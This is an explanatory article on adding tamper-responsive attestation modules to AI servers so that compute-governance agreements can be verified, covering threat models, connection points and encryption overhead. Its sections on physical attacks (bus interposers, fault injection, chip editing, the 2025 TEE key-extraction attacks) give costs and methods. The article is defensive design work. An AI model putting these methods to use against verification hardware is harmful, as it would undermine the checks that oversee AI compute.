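# Adding tamper-responsive attestation hardware to servers already in service, and verifying that it works

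## What a tamper-responsive attestation module does

A tamper-responsive attestation module is a small sealed computer that engineers add to a server. It identifies the server and measures the software it runs, signs a report of the results with a secret key, and erases the key if someone tries to open or interfere with the module. A signed report of a device's identity and state is called an attestation, and anyone who trusts the module can check it remotely.

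Most of the current interest comes from artificial intelligence. AI developers train and run their models on accelerators, chips that perform large numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and governments may want proof of how a company or a rival state uses them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses the claims that such hardware could support, including how much computation a training run used, how many accelerators worked together and where they are. Ideally, an inspector could check these claims without seeing the model or its data. The prover operates the server and makes the claims, and the verifier checks them. Between rival states, the prover owns the building, employs the technicians and may have years alone with the equipment, so the module has to work while the prover controls it.

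### The server

The module is installed in a host server, a computer built around its accelerators. The server's processor (CPU) starts the machine, runs the operating system and assigns work. High-bandwidth memory beside each accelerator holds the numbers that make up the model and the intermediate results of the calculation. A network interface card connects the server to others, because training the largest models takes thousands of accelerators working on one job. A small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, lets staff monitor the server over a separate network. PCIe is the standard data connection between add-on cards and the rest of the server.

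A module could go in an empty PCIe slot, or it could replace a network card or, where it sits on a plug-in card, the management controller. In Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators, one tray holds four accelerators, two processors, four network cards and eight PCIe slots for storage drives. Petrie and Aarne note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that some of these slots may be unused.

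Where the module connects matters because data moves at very different rates in different parts of the server. For Nvidia's H100 accelerator, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes a second between the chip and its memory, 900 gigabytes a second over the links between neighbouring accelerators, and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe. A module on the PCIe connection could copy at most about 4% of the data that moves between an accelerator and its memory, so it would have to work from samples.

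### One attestation exchange

Attestation relies on digital signatures. The signing device holds a long secret number, called a private key, and uses it to sign messages. The device's maker publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but cannot feasibly use to forge one. The module also uses a hash function, a calculation that reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint.

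Before the module enters service, the verifier records its public key *K* and the fingerprints of the software that the host server is supposed to run. This step is enrolment. An exchange then goes as follows:

1. The verifier generates a fresh random number *N*, known as a nonce, and sends it to the module.
2. The module measures the host server. In a simple case it reads the server's firmware, the low-level code that starts the machine, and computes the fingerprint *m*.
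3. The module joins *N* and *m* into one message and signs it with its private key *k*, which gives *s* = Sign(*k*, *N* ‖ *m*). It returns *m* and *s*.
4. The verifier uses *K* to check that *s* is a valid signature on the number it has just sent together with *m*. It then looks for *m* in its list of accepted fingerprints.

The nonce prevents the prover from replaying an old answer, because a report from January contains January's number and fails the check in June. The signature identifies the module that produced the report. Neither shows that the server's software is acceptable. If the signature is valid but the fingerprint is unfamiliar, the verifier can tell only that the server runs software that hasn't been approved, so somebody has to keep the list of good fingerprints up to date.

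The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the Internet, divides the checking between two parties in its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. An "attester" produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" appraises the evidence, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester, as a bank might do before a transaction. Under a treaty, an inspectorate could act as verifier for the member governments. A government that doubted the inspectorate would want some control over the nonce. The IETF's draft *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) lets the relying party either create the nonce itself or find the nonce in the result and check freshness itself.

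All of this assumes that *k* exists in only one place. Suppose a prover has promised to use a thousand servers only for running existing models, but manages to copy the keys of all thousand modules. An ordinary laptop can then answer every challenge by signing the verifier's new nonce together with the fingerprint of the approved software. Every check succeeds, even if the servers are training a new model or have left the country. More frequent challenges don't help, because the laptop can answer those too.

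A prover who copies the key from one module can misreport that module's server, or the whole fleet if the maker put the same key in every module. Researchers with physical access have already copied attestation keys out of trusted execution environments (TEEs), the isolated areas inside commercial processors that produce similar reports.

### Resisting, showing and responding to tampering

Designers can protect the key in several ways, and devices often combine them. A tamper-resistant device is hard to get into, for example because its circuits are encased in hard resin, but it does nothing once someone succeeds. A tamper-evident device keeps a trace of the attempt, such as a broken seal, for an inspector to find later. A tamper-responsive device detects the attempt as it happens and responds immediately, usually by erasing its keys (zeroisation).

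Which of these a verifier needs depends on what the prover is claiming. For claims about past use, Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices without detection. If inspectors visit every three months, a broken seal found in June discredits everything the module has signed since March and exposes the prover. That may be all the deterrence an agreement requires. A tamper-evident enclosure is also simpler to build, since it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, but it does require regular inspections and reliable seals. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, although Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to do this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

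When the promise is about future use, the hardware has to react to tampering. A state that has decided to break a treaty openly does not care whether an inspector finds a broken seal, and the forbidden training run may be over by the time the inspector arrives. Erasing the signing key is not enough, because the accelerator can still compute without a working module. For this use, Petrie and Aarne ask for a response that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can get around the restriction. Protecting secrets also calls for a response, because a thief who wants a valuable model may need to break into only one machine, and evidence of the theft does not bring the model back.

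Even on its own, key erasure can alert the verifier to possible tampering remotely, which a seal cannot do. A module that has lost its key can no longer answer a challenge. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device send a frequent "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any device that misses one. A power cut or a faulty cable can also cause a missed signal, but the verifier knows which server to inspect and does not have to wait for the next scheduled visit.

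### From bank security modules to flexHEG

Keeping a key secret from the person who holds the device is a much older problem than AI. Anderson, Bond and colleagues (2005), in *Cryptographic processors*, trace the history back to military cipher machines and to the modules that encrypt bank customers' PINs for cash machines. In the 1980s, IBM's Abyss project explored tamper-responsive hardware as a defence against software piracy. That work led to the IBM 4758, a plug-in card with a complete small computer inside a tamper-sensing package. The card earned the world's first certificate at the highest level of FIPS 140-1, the US government's standard for such devices, as Smith, Perez and colleagues describe in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (1999). They divide the defence into detecting every attack and responding by erasing the card's secrets before the attacker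 reaches them.

The IBM 4758 already had much of what an attestation module needs. Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues (2001) explain in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* that its circuits erased the card's secrets when they detected signs of penetration, extreme temperature, abnormal voltage or radiation. The circuits did this without waiting for software, which the team considered too slow and unreliable. Each card generated its own initial secret from a hardware source of randomness, so an attacker who broke one card learned nothing about the others. Outsiders could find out exactly which applications a card was running and check the answer against a root certificate that IBM established at the factory. A damaged card might still run the same applications, but it could no longer authenticate itself.

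The 4758 attested to software inside its own package. The proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would enlarge the package to include the AI accelerator. The idea came from David "davidad" Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report, worked it out in detail, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by the same group, revised it. Each accelerator, or group of accelerators, shares a sealed enclosure with an auxiliary "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world and can see the data and instructions that go in and out. Guarantee processors on many devices can pool their records into one signed claim, for instance that a model took less than a stated amount of computation to train, without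 disclosing the actual figure. They can also enforce rules if the parties want. Because rival states would all have to trust the device, both reports call for a fully open-source design that anyone can audit.

In the 2024 version, tampering causes the module to wipe all secrets and permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing microscopic fuses on the chip. In the 2025 version, the enclosure wipes the secrets, including the key that signs claims, and disabling the chip is optional. Petrie and colleagues also keep the tamper circuits entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set them off remotely. An owner who fears that a foreign government might switch off a data centre would probably insist on this. The 2024 report mentions a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf components for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. Its builders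 did not expect it to meet the full security requirements.

### Why retrofit

The most secure place for a guarantee processor is inside the accelerator chip, but replacing the accelerators now in use would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in mechanisms would displace the older ones in frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models, 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts serious work. Chip designers would first need roughly 1 to 4 years to add the mechanism to all leading accelerators. After the new generation launched, the old one would then stay useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, the transition would be complete between about September 2030 and late 2034.

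The displacement period comes from data collected by the research institute Epoch AI, which found that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, new chips make up most of the total long before the old ones wear out. Nvidia's Volta generation made up 93% of the installed computing power in the second quarter of 2020, when its successor Ampere first appeared in the data. Its share fell to 11% by the beginning of 2023 and 4% a year later, but the Volta chips still in service in early 2024 had about as much computing power as in 2020. Displacement therefore leaves the old hardware running, which matters for any agreement that covers more than the frontier.

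Displacement would take longer if growth slowed, but there is little sign of that so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The length of the redesign period is less certain. Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules, and Petrie and Aarne give 1 to 4 years as a rough estimate, noting that some sources say a major architectural change takes three years.

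They expect to see a retrofit, or a firmware update that gives existing components the same job, deployed within two to four years if integration turns out to be straightforward. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for the chip designers. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of retrofitting, because two to four years is the time until deployment can happen, and fitting a module to every one of the many relevant servers would take longer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, and a redesign can't add anything to chips that already exist. Retrofitting may also be the only option for a treaty concluded at short notice, or for accelerators in countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest generation. It depends less on the manufacturer's cooperation, and outsiders can audit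 a small separate device more easily than a block inside a proprietary chip.

A retrofitted module is less securely connected to the accelerator than a mechanism built into the chip. Signals that stay inside a chip are very difficult to alter, whereas the module reads the host server through connectors and components that the prover can reach. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify what the module reads from accelerator memory over PCIe. The report would then be wrong even though the key was intact and every signature valid. The prover could also detach the module from the accelerator more easily, which is the argument for extending the enclosure around parts of the host server. It could withhold some servers from retrofitting, which is harder when the mechanism is manufactured as part of the chip. A retrofit can't use fuses distributed through the accelerator to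 disable it, although Petrie and Aarne think that added capacitors could do so by sending an excessive voltage through the chip.

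## Deciding which attackers the module must stop

Someone with enough time and money can probably defeat any module, so designers start by writing a threat model. In it they state what the module protects, who might attack it, what those attackers can reach and spend, and what an attack must achieve to count as a success. They also list the attacks they chose not to defend against. A user who misses that list may rely on protection the module wasn't designed to provide.

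In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, for example, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits into each accelerator. Each circuit blocks part of the chip's work unless it has recently received a signed licence. The goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so an attacker who unlocks a handful has not succeeded. The main attacker is a secret non-state project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. A more ambitious version of the threat model adds a state that attacks the chips openly, may have helped to design or manufacture them, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. Petrie also wants to protect the chips' owner, so nobody should be able to use the circuits to block legitimate work, leak data or alter calculations.

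An attack on an attestation module succeeds when the verifier accepts false reports about enough servers to hide whatever the prover has promised not to do. The number of servers needed depends on the agreement.

### Three tiers of attacker

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorts attackers into three tiers. The first is companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. Ansari expects them mostly to exploit flaws in software and rules, for instance by altering firmware where the startup checks are weak or by disguising a training run as other work. Signed firmware and secure boot, in which a device checks the signature on its startup code before running it, can in principle counter much of this.

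The second tier consists of well-funded non-state groups operating in countries with lax enforcement. They can buy equipment that infers a key from a chip's power consumption or radio emissions, or that disturbs the chip while it checks a licence. Ansari expects them to attack selected devices this way, but not on an industrial scale.

The third tier is states, which have access to failure-analysis laboratories. Engineers normally use these laboratories to find out why chips malfunction, but the same instruments can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. The greater danger is a hidden change made during design or manufacture (a hardware trojan), because it affects a whole production run at once.

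Ansari then sets a different standard for each kind of attacker. For companies and non-state groups, cheating should cost more than complying. For states, tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on detecting violations of nuclear agreements.

The tiers rank attackers by resources, but access matters just as much. A company that runs a data centre can open its own servers whenever it likes. Some of the physical attacks published in 2025 required less than $1,000 of equipment, so a designer can't assume that commercial attackers will use only software attacks. Nvidia designed the H100's existing protections for clouds in which customers share hardware, and Ansari notes that these protections do not defend the accelerator itself against physical attack.

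### Covert and overt attackers

O'Gara and colleagues divide attackers who will spend heavily into those who want to avoid discovery and those who don't care who finds out. The same state could attack covertly for the first three years of a treaty and then openly on the day it withdraws.

A covert attacker has to keep every module answering challenges and every enclosure looking intact, and has to trust everyone who takes part. This gets harder as the number of altered devices grows. Suppose that the prover has tampered with a fraction *f* of the modules, that inspectors examine *k* modules chosen at random from a large fleet, and that each examination of an altered module exposes the tampering with probability *d*. The chance of catching at least one is then about

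1 − (1 − *fd*)^*k*

If inspectors examine 50 of a prover's 10,000 modules and detect tampering only half the time, the chance of discovery is 92% if the prover has altered 1,000 modules, but about 0.25% if it has altered only one. Even mediocre inspections can therefore deter large-scale cheating, though not the theft of a secret from one machine.

None of this deters an overt attacker, so Ansari's standard of tamper evidence covers only a state that acts covertly. The designers of a retrofit that only signs reports should treat such a state as its main adversary and state that they are doing so.

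### Physical attacks in order of difficulty

The least demanding physical attack is bus probing, in which the attacker reads or alters the signals between chips. The attacker needs an open server and access to a connector or circuit board, and the equipment can be cheap. The attack's success depends on whether the designers encrypted and authenticated those connections, and whether the enclosure covers them.

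Replacing components takes more soldering skill. The attacker swaps a chip or board for a counterfeit, or for a genuine part from another machine. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for data-centre AI, which suggests that this sort of work can be done at industrial scale. They suggest defending against it with component pairing, in which parts compare identities and do not work in an unfamiliar combination.

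In a fault injection attack, the attacker briefly disturbs a chip, for example through its supply voltage or with a laser, to make it skip or fail a check. Petrie and Aarne warn that a device without protection against voltage disturbances may accept firmware with an invalid signature. Petrie argues that such attacks are usually unreliable, and that an attacker would have to make them work on thousands of separate circuits in each accelerator. A small module may have only one signature check to attack, so it depends much more than an accelerator does on circuits that detect the disturbance and reset the device.

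Attackers can read out secrets with equipment that varies widely in price. The cheaper attacks measure power consumption or radio emissions from outside while the chip uses its key. In the most expensive, a laboratory opens the chip and probes it directly. Defending against these attacks depends on cryptographic circuits that behave the same way regardless of the key, and on an enclosure that keeps instruments away. Petrie's off-switch design largely avoids the problem, because a circuit that only checks licences needs to hold only a public key. An attestation module has to sign its own reports, so it always contains a private key worth stealing.

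Chip editing is the most demanding attack on this list. A focused ion beam (FIB) cuts and deposits material on the chip at nanometre scale, so an attacker might disconnect a security circuit or permanently fix its output at one value. Defences include duplicate circuits and a layout that places security logic beside logic the chip needs, so a careless cut ruins the chip.

The order may change over time. O'Gara and colleagues report that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are becoming cheaper, and that machine learning has improved the analysis of power and emission measurements. But chips are also getting smaller features and more layers of wiring, which makes a particular circuit harder to find and reach. The sharpest recent change was at the easy end of the list. Designers need to review the threat model during the module's life, particularly if it will stay in service longer than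 the accelerators it monitors.

### The 2025 attacks on server processors

In September and October 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the trusted execution environments in Intel and AMD server processors. Intel's SGX isolates an individual program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares hardware with others. All three attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

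The processors encrypt protected data before sending it to memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of the attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, to a weakness in this encryption. While the key stays the same, identical data at the same address always produces identical ciphertext, so an eavesdropper can recognise recurring values without decrypting them. In TEE.fail, that was enough to recover a signing key. WireTap, the third attack, also relied on recognising repeated values. Battering RAM went beyond eavesdropping and redirected memory accesses.

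The table compares the results that *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), KU Leuven, Intel (2025) and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* report for the three attacks. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Products affected | Equipment cost | What the attackers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A key for forging SGX attestations, in under 45 minutes |
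| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV with DDR4 | Under €50 | On SGX, the ability to read and write protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key; signing keys from inside an AMD protected virtual machine |

Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for intercepting memory traffic at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. They also had to modify the server's operating system, which is no obstacle to a prover, who already controls it. Working out how the machine distributes data across its memory took expertise, but later attackers can start from what the team has published.

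The Intel key came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With it, the team could sign any SGX or TDX report on a computer with no protection. They showed the consequences on BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain that handles millions of dollars each month. A dishonest operator there could extract secrets and profit from seeing other people's transactions first, without detection.

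Chuang and colleagues also presented an attestation report from an Nvidia accelerator in a different computer as though it came from their own. Users who checked would have seen a valid Nvidia report while their work ran with no TEE protection. The team did not need to break the accelerator or copy its key, because the report was genuine and nothing reliably tied the accelerator to the computer presenting the report. A retrofitted module has the same weakness if its installers don't bind it firmly to the host server.

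Intel and AMD do not regard any of this as a failure of their products. Intel considers such attacks outside the protection that its memory encryption offers, a limit it published in 2021, and did not plan to issue a CVE (a public vulnerability listing) for WireTap or Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice about the later attack, Intel maintained this position for its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

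The vendors' position makes sense for a data centre whose operator keeps intruders away from the servers. Under a treaty, that operator is the prover, so a verifier who relied on these processors alone would be relying on the party it is checking to provide the physical security.

A software update is unlikely to close the gap. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors through an update, according to Chuang and colleagues. Intel does say that an optional integrity mode in some newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted this class of attack by varying the encryption on every write. Switching to the weaker method let Intel increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic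 as of 2026.

A dedicated module doesn't face the same trade-off. It needs very little memory to hold a key and sign a short report, so its designers can keep the key and the signing inside a single chip, where an interposer can't intercept anything useful. They still have to protect the connections through which the module measures the host server. According to KU Leuven, someone with access to the motherboard can carry out Battering RAM without leaving any trace. Inspectors therefore need an enclosure that shows evidence of tampering to detect such an attack on those connections.

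### Chip editing and the cost of scale

Experts disagree about how much chip editing would cost. In an online forum, a founder of the hardware security company TamperSec estimated that a single edit would probably cost less than about $1,000. Petrie argues that the features of advanced chips are finer than most common ion-beam tools can resolve.

The two positions are partly compatible. Less common tools may be precise enough, and a low price for laboratory time does not indicate how often an edit succeeds. Neither estimate is based on a demonstrated edit of a current AI accelerator. Petrie's point about resolution applies to chips made with advanced processes, and would not hold for a module whose security chip came from an older production line with larger features.

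For an agreement that covers thousands of servers, a rough sum is more informative than the price of one edit:

total cost = preparation + number of devices × cost per device

The attacker pays once for preparation, which includes studying the design, developing the attack and ruining some test devices. As the number of devices attacked grows, preparation adds less to the average cost, and the cost of attacking each device eventually makes up most of that average.

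If editing each chip costs $1,000, the forum's figure, and we assume it takes one day of laboratory preparation, then editing 10,000 chips costs $10 million and takes 10,000 laboratory days, on top of the initial research. The money is only 1% of the budget of Petrie's hypothetical secret project, so Ansari's claim that such attacks are economically implausible doesn't hold at this price. Laboratory time is a bigger obstacle, because one laboratory working every day would need 27 years, and 100 laboratories would need 100 days. A state might manage that openly, but a covert project would have to hide the laboratories, their staff and a steady traffic of chips in and out of the data centre.

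An interposer also costs about $1,000, but the attacker can reuse it on the next server. Suppose that each of 10,000 servers required a separate 45-minute attack, the longest that WireTap took. Ten technicians with ten sets of equipment could finish in under 100 working days, for less than $10,000 in hardware. Attacks with similar upfront prices can therefore pose very different threats, and a red team that reports only whether it broke one device omits what a verifier most needs to know, which is the cost of attacking many.

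Designers can reverse this calculation to set a target. An attacker with $1 billion to spend on 10,000 devices can spend up to $100,000 on each, minus that device's share of the preparation costs. A module that costs $1,000 to defeat is a factor of 100 below that, so inspectors or sensors would have to catch the attacker. Petrie's embedded circuits are meant to exceed the target through repetition. If an attacker had to disable 5,000 circuits in each accelerator at $1,000 per edit, defeating one accelerator would cost $5 million. Even if doing many edits in one session cut the price by 99%, the total would be $50,000. Designers cannot apply this approach directly to a retrofitted module, because the module sits outside the accelerator and an attacker may need to defeat only one key or one check.

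Designers can also make attacks harder to prepare. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using a variety of designs, so that a successful method works on only part of the fleet. They also point out that regularly replacing hardware forces attackers to start again, and they assume accelerators last around three years. Replacement helps less with a retrofit if the same module design stays in service through several generations of servers.

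The calculation holds only if the attacker must repeat the work for every device. In TEE.fail, one stolen Intel key could sign reports for any number of computers, because the services that checked those reports accepted any processor with valid credentials. Some of those services have since started to restrict access to particular processors in known, physically secure locations. A verifier can apply the same restriction at enrolment by recording which server each module's own key belongs to. An attacker would then have to steal 10,000 keys to forge reports for 10,000 servers.

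## Choosing where to connect the module and how much to enclose

A retrofitted module can report only on the data that reaches it, so the connection point determines which claims the module can support. It also determines how much of the server the enclosure must cover, since the prover could alter any unsealed component between the module and the accelerator.

### Five places to connect

The simplest module is an external power sensor, which measures how much electricity the server or accelerator draws. One flexHEG prototype works this way. A card in a spare PCIe slot can read an Nvidia accelerator's memory without going through the processor, because Nvidia allows other companies' devices to do this. Engineers could also replace the network card or the plug-in management controller, called a Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM). Another option is to put a controller between the accelerator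 and the rest of the server, so that data has to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne call a component in this position an interlock.

| Connection point | What it can observe | What it can block | How easily the prover can fake its readings | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External power sensor | Power use over time | Nothing | Hard without rewiring, but different workloads can look alike | Server operator |
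| PCIe card | Samples of accelerator memory | Nothing | Possible for a skilled attacker, through the components between card and memory | Server operator; Nvidia, if its confidential-computing mode is on |
| Replaced network card | Traffic between servers; samples of memory | Traffic between servers | Hard for traffic through the card, easier for memory samples | Operator, whose network software depends on the card |
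| Replaced DC-SCM | Board power and server status; perhaps samples of memory | Usually only the whole server, by switching it off | Easier, because it is off the main data path | Server maker and operator |
| Controller in the data path | All data and commands on that link | Anything on that link | Hard, if the seal covers the link and the accelerator has no other | Operator; accelerator maker too, if the link is proprietary |

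Power readings can show that a supposedly idle accelerator is busy, but they reveal little about what it is computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that even detailed power data cannot yet reliably identify a workload that nobody has tried to disguise. Detailed readings also carry a risk for the prover, because at 1,000 samples a second they can leak data from an accelerator even in confidential-computing mode, which protects customers' data from the cloud operator. Harack and colleagues prefer to use aggregated readings as a separate check on other evidence. A prover who fed a PCIe card false memory contents would then have to falsify the electricity figures as well.

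Nvidia's confidential-computing mode currently blocks other companies' devices, including the PCIe card, from accessing memory, so Nvidia would have to change the mode or the operator would have to leave it off. The card's slow PCIe connection also makes it hard to take a consistent snapshot. Copying an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory takes at least 0.6 seconds, during which the accelerator could overwrite all of it more than 20 times unless it pauses.

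Replacing the network card is more promising for checking claims about how many accelerators worked together. Current cards carry up to 100 gigabytes a second and already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits. Petrie and Aarne point out that Amazon fits its own cards in its NVL72 systems, so the swap is practical, although other cloud companies would have to adapt their network software. But data sent over NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between accelerators, doesn't pass through the card. In an NVL72, that includes all the traffic among the rack's 72 accelerators, so a job that fits in one rack could run with almost nothing passing through the card.

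The DC-SCM is probably the easiest component to replace, since the server's performance hardly depends on it. Nvidia's version for the NVL72 is about 10% smaller than the standard but has the same electrical connections.

### Observing the data or controlling it

An observing module works from a copy or a sample. If the module breaks down, the server keeps running, and the module doesn't have to keep pace with every new generation of accelerator. But the verifier has to trust whatever supplies the copy, and the module can't stop anything.

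A controller in the data path receives the original data and passes it on to the accelerator, so the prover can't send the two different data unless somebody tampers with the link between them. The controller can also refuse to pass on commands or data. Petrie and Aarne add that it can treat the accelerator as a black box, so the controller's designers need less information from the manufacturer. But the controller must handle the link's full speed, and a fault in it takes the accelerator out of service.

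A controller that encrypts outgoing data can also control which accelerators work together. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each module receives a list of the devices it may send data to, generates a temporary key, and encrypts that key separately for each approved device. Other devices receive only ciphertext. This would let a developer prove that a training run used no more than an agreed set of accelerators, because no accelerator outside the set could have read the data. To save work, each sender uses the same key for all its recipients, so an attacker who breaks one module can read and forge messages from every sender that module listens to. Petrie and Aarne suggest that modules occasionally sign a fingerprint of their past traffic with their private keys, which would expose the forgeries.

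A compromise between the two positions is to let existing hardware keep moving the data while the module reads the buffer through which all of it passes. This lowers the speed requirement, but somebody still has to build access to the buffer, which is difficult on the fastest links. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that tapping all communication between accelerators would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary hardware, some of it in the same package as the chip. The tap is also useless if the traffic is encrypted and nobody shares the key. Verifying precise claims might require a sensor or tap for every accelerator, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

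### Two controllers for older accelerators

Two research teams have designed controllers for accelerators that have no security features of their own. Both teams wanted to protect a cloud customer's data from the cloud operator, but their designs also show what is needed to control the connection to an unmodified accelerator.

*ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) places a controller between the accelerator and the server's PCIe connection. PCIe carries everything in packets, each with a header giving its type, sender, destination and memory address. The controller checks the header against two tables of rules, using the first to reject packets from unauthorised senders and the second to decide how to treat the rest. It decrypts and checks packets that contain sensitive data such as model parameters, checks commands for alterations, and passes on routine signals unchanged. A small program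 in a protected virtual machine on the server's processor encrypts the data before it is sent. The accelerator, its drivers and the customer's applications need no changes.

The team built the controller on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. They tested it with three Nvidia accelerators, including the A100, and one each from Tenstorrent and Enflame. When an A100 ran a 7-billion-parameter language model, total response time rose by 0.05% to 5.67%. The increases above 5% occurred when the accelerator handled 24 or more questions at once, which is closer to how a commercial service would use it. The wait for the first word grew by up to 6.13%.

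These results cover inference on single machines, not training across many machines. Each controller serves one accelerator and works only over PCIe. It doesn't support SXM, the socket for the Nvidia accelerators common in large clusters. Wang and colleagues think they could adapt the design to other connectors if the data format were open, which for Nvidia's links would require Nvidia's help.

*Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* (Dhar, Sridhara et al., 2024) proposes a controller for each rack that encrypts traffic between the rack's older devices and protected processors elsewhere. When two older devices in the rack communicate, the controller skips encryption and only checks that they belong to the same job. It resets each device to its factory state before a new customer receives it.

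The team produced a circuit layout for the part of the controller that handles data, at 0.46 square millimetres in a 28-nanometre process, but didn't manufacture it. They ran the management functions on an FPGA. Their tests combined the simulated controller with a real AMD server, Huawei Ascend accelerators and simulated storage drives. The average overhead was 1.5% to 5%, and the highest overhead for AI work was 5.3%, on an image-recognition model.

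Dhar and colleagues calculate that one such circuit could serve up to 2,236 accelerators, but only for an image model that needs about 5 megabytes a second per accelerator. The circuit carries about 13 gigabytes a second, so it would take about 70 circuits to handle the NVLink traffic of one H100. The low overhead is therefore weak evidence that overhead would also be low when training large models.

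Both designs depend on physical protection that neither team tested against an attacker. The older accelerators can't decrypt anything, so the controller has to send them unencrypted data, which an attacker could read by probing the wiring between them. Wang and colleagues put the controller, accelerator and wiring in a sealed chassis with pressure and temperature sensors. The controller's root of trust reads the sensors periodically and includes the result in its attestations. Dhar and colleagues assume a container with pressure and vibration sensors, and their design resets the controller and devices when the sensors detect tampering. Neither design covers side channels, such as power consumption that varies with the data. Wang and colleagues also assume that the accelerator's firmware is trustworthy.

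A verifier would have to change more than the chassis. Both designs rely on protected virtual machines, and the 2025 attacks extracted keys from such machines. Both also let the customer choose the rules, so when the customer is the prover, the verifier has to approve the rules and the module has to include them in its signed report.

### The cost of encrypting the traffic

Any link that leaves the enclosure has to carry encrypted data if the prover's secrets, or the verifier's confidence in the readings, depend on it. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost from the number of operations that encryption requires. AES-256, a standard cipher, applies 14 rounds of about four operations to the data, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Detecting alterations adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 performs 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so for a link that carries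 *B* bytes a second:

share of the H100's computing power = 75 × *B* / (1.98 × 10^15)

This gives about 0.5% for 128 gigabytes a second of PCIe traffic, 3.4% for 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, and 11% for 3 terabytes a second between the chip and its memory. (Petrie and Aarne's printed formula for PCIe uses the memory rate by mistake, although their result of 0.5% is right.)

These percentages indicate the size of the task, not the slowdown a user would notice. The H100 reaches its headline speed on matrix multiplication, using circuits that are of little use for encryption. A dedicated circuit would do the encryption instead, and Petrie and Aarne treat the percentages as a rough guide to that circuit's energy use and size. The circuit need not cause much delay, because with AES-GCM, the method they consider, it can prepare a stream of secret bits in advance and combine them with the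 data in one quick step.

In practice, coordination can add far more delay than the encryption arithmetic. An early version of ccAI exchanged a separate request for each small piece of data and took around nine times as long to answer questions as the final version, which groups the requests. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which the H100's confidential-computing mode increased response time by more than 20%. An allowance of 0.5% for PCIe encryption is therefore probably too low.

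The required speed is also rising quickly. According to VentureBeat, NVLink carries 1.8 terabytes a second for each Nvidia Blackwell accelerator and 3.6 for each Rubin, Blackwell's successor, while memory bandwidth rises from about 8 to 22 terabytes a second. Computing power grows at a similar pace, so encryption takes a roughly constant share of it, but a separate module has to keep up with the absolute speed. A Rubin accelerator's NVLink traffic is 36 times what the fastest network cards that Petrie and Aarne describe can handle. A retrofitted controller can reasonably encrypt network traffic, but it is easier to keep NVLink entirely inside the enclosure than to encrypt it.

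### Where to draw the boundary

The smallest enclosure covers only the module and protects its signing key. To protect the readings too, designers can enclose an accelerator chip, its circuit board, a tray or server, a rack, or an entire room.

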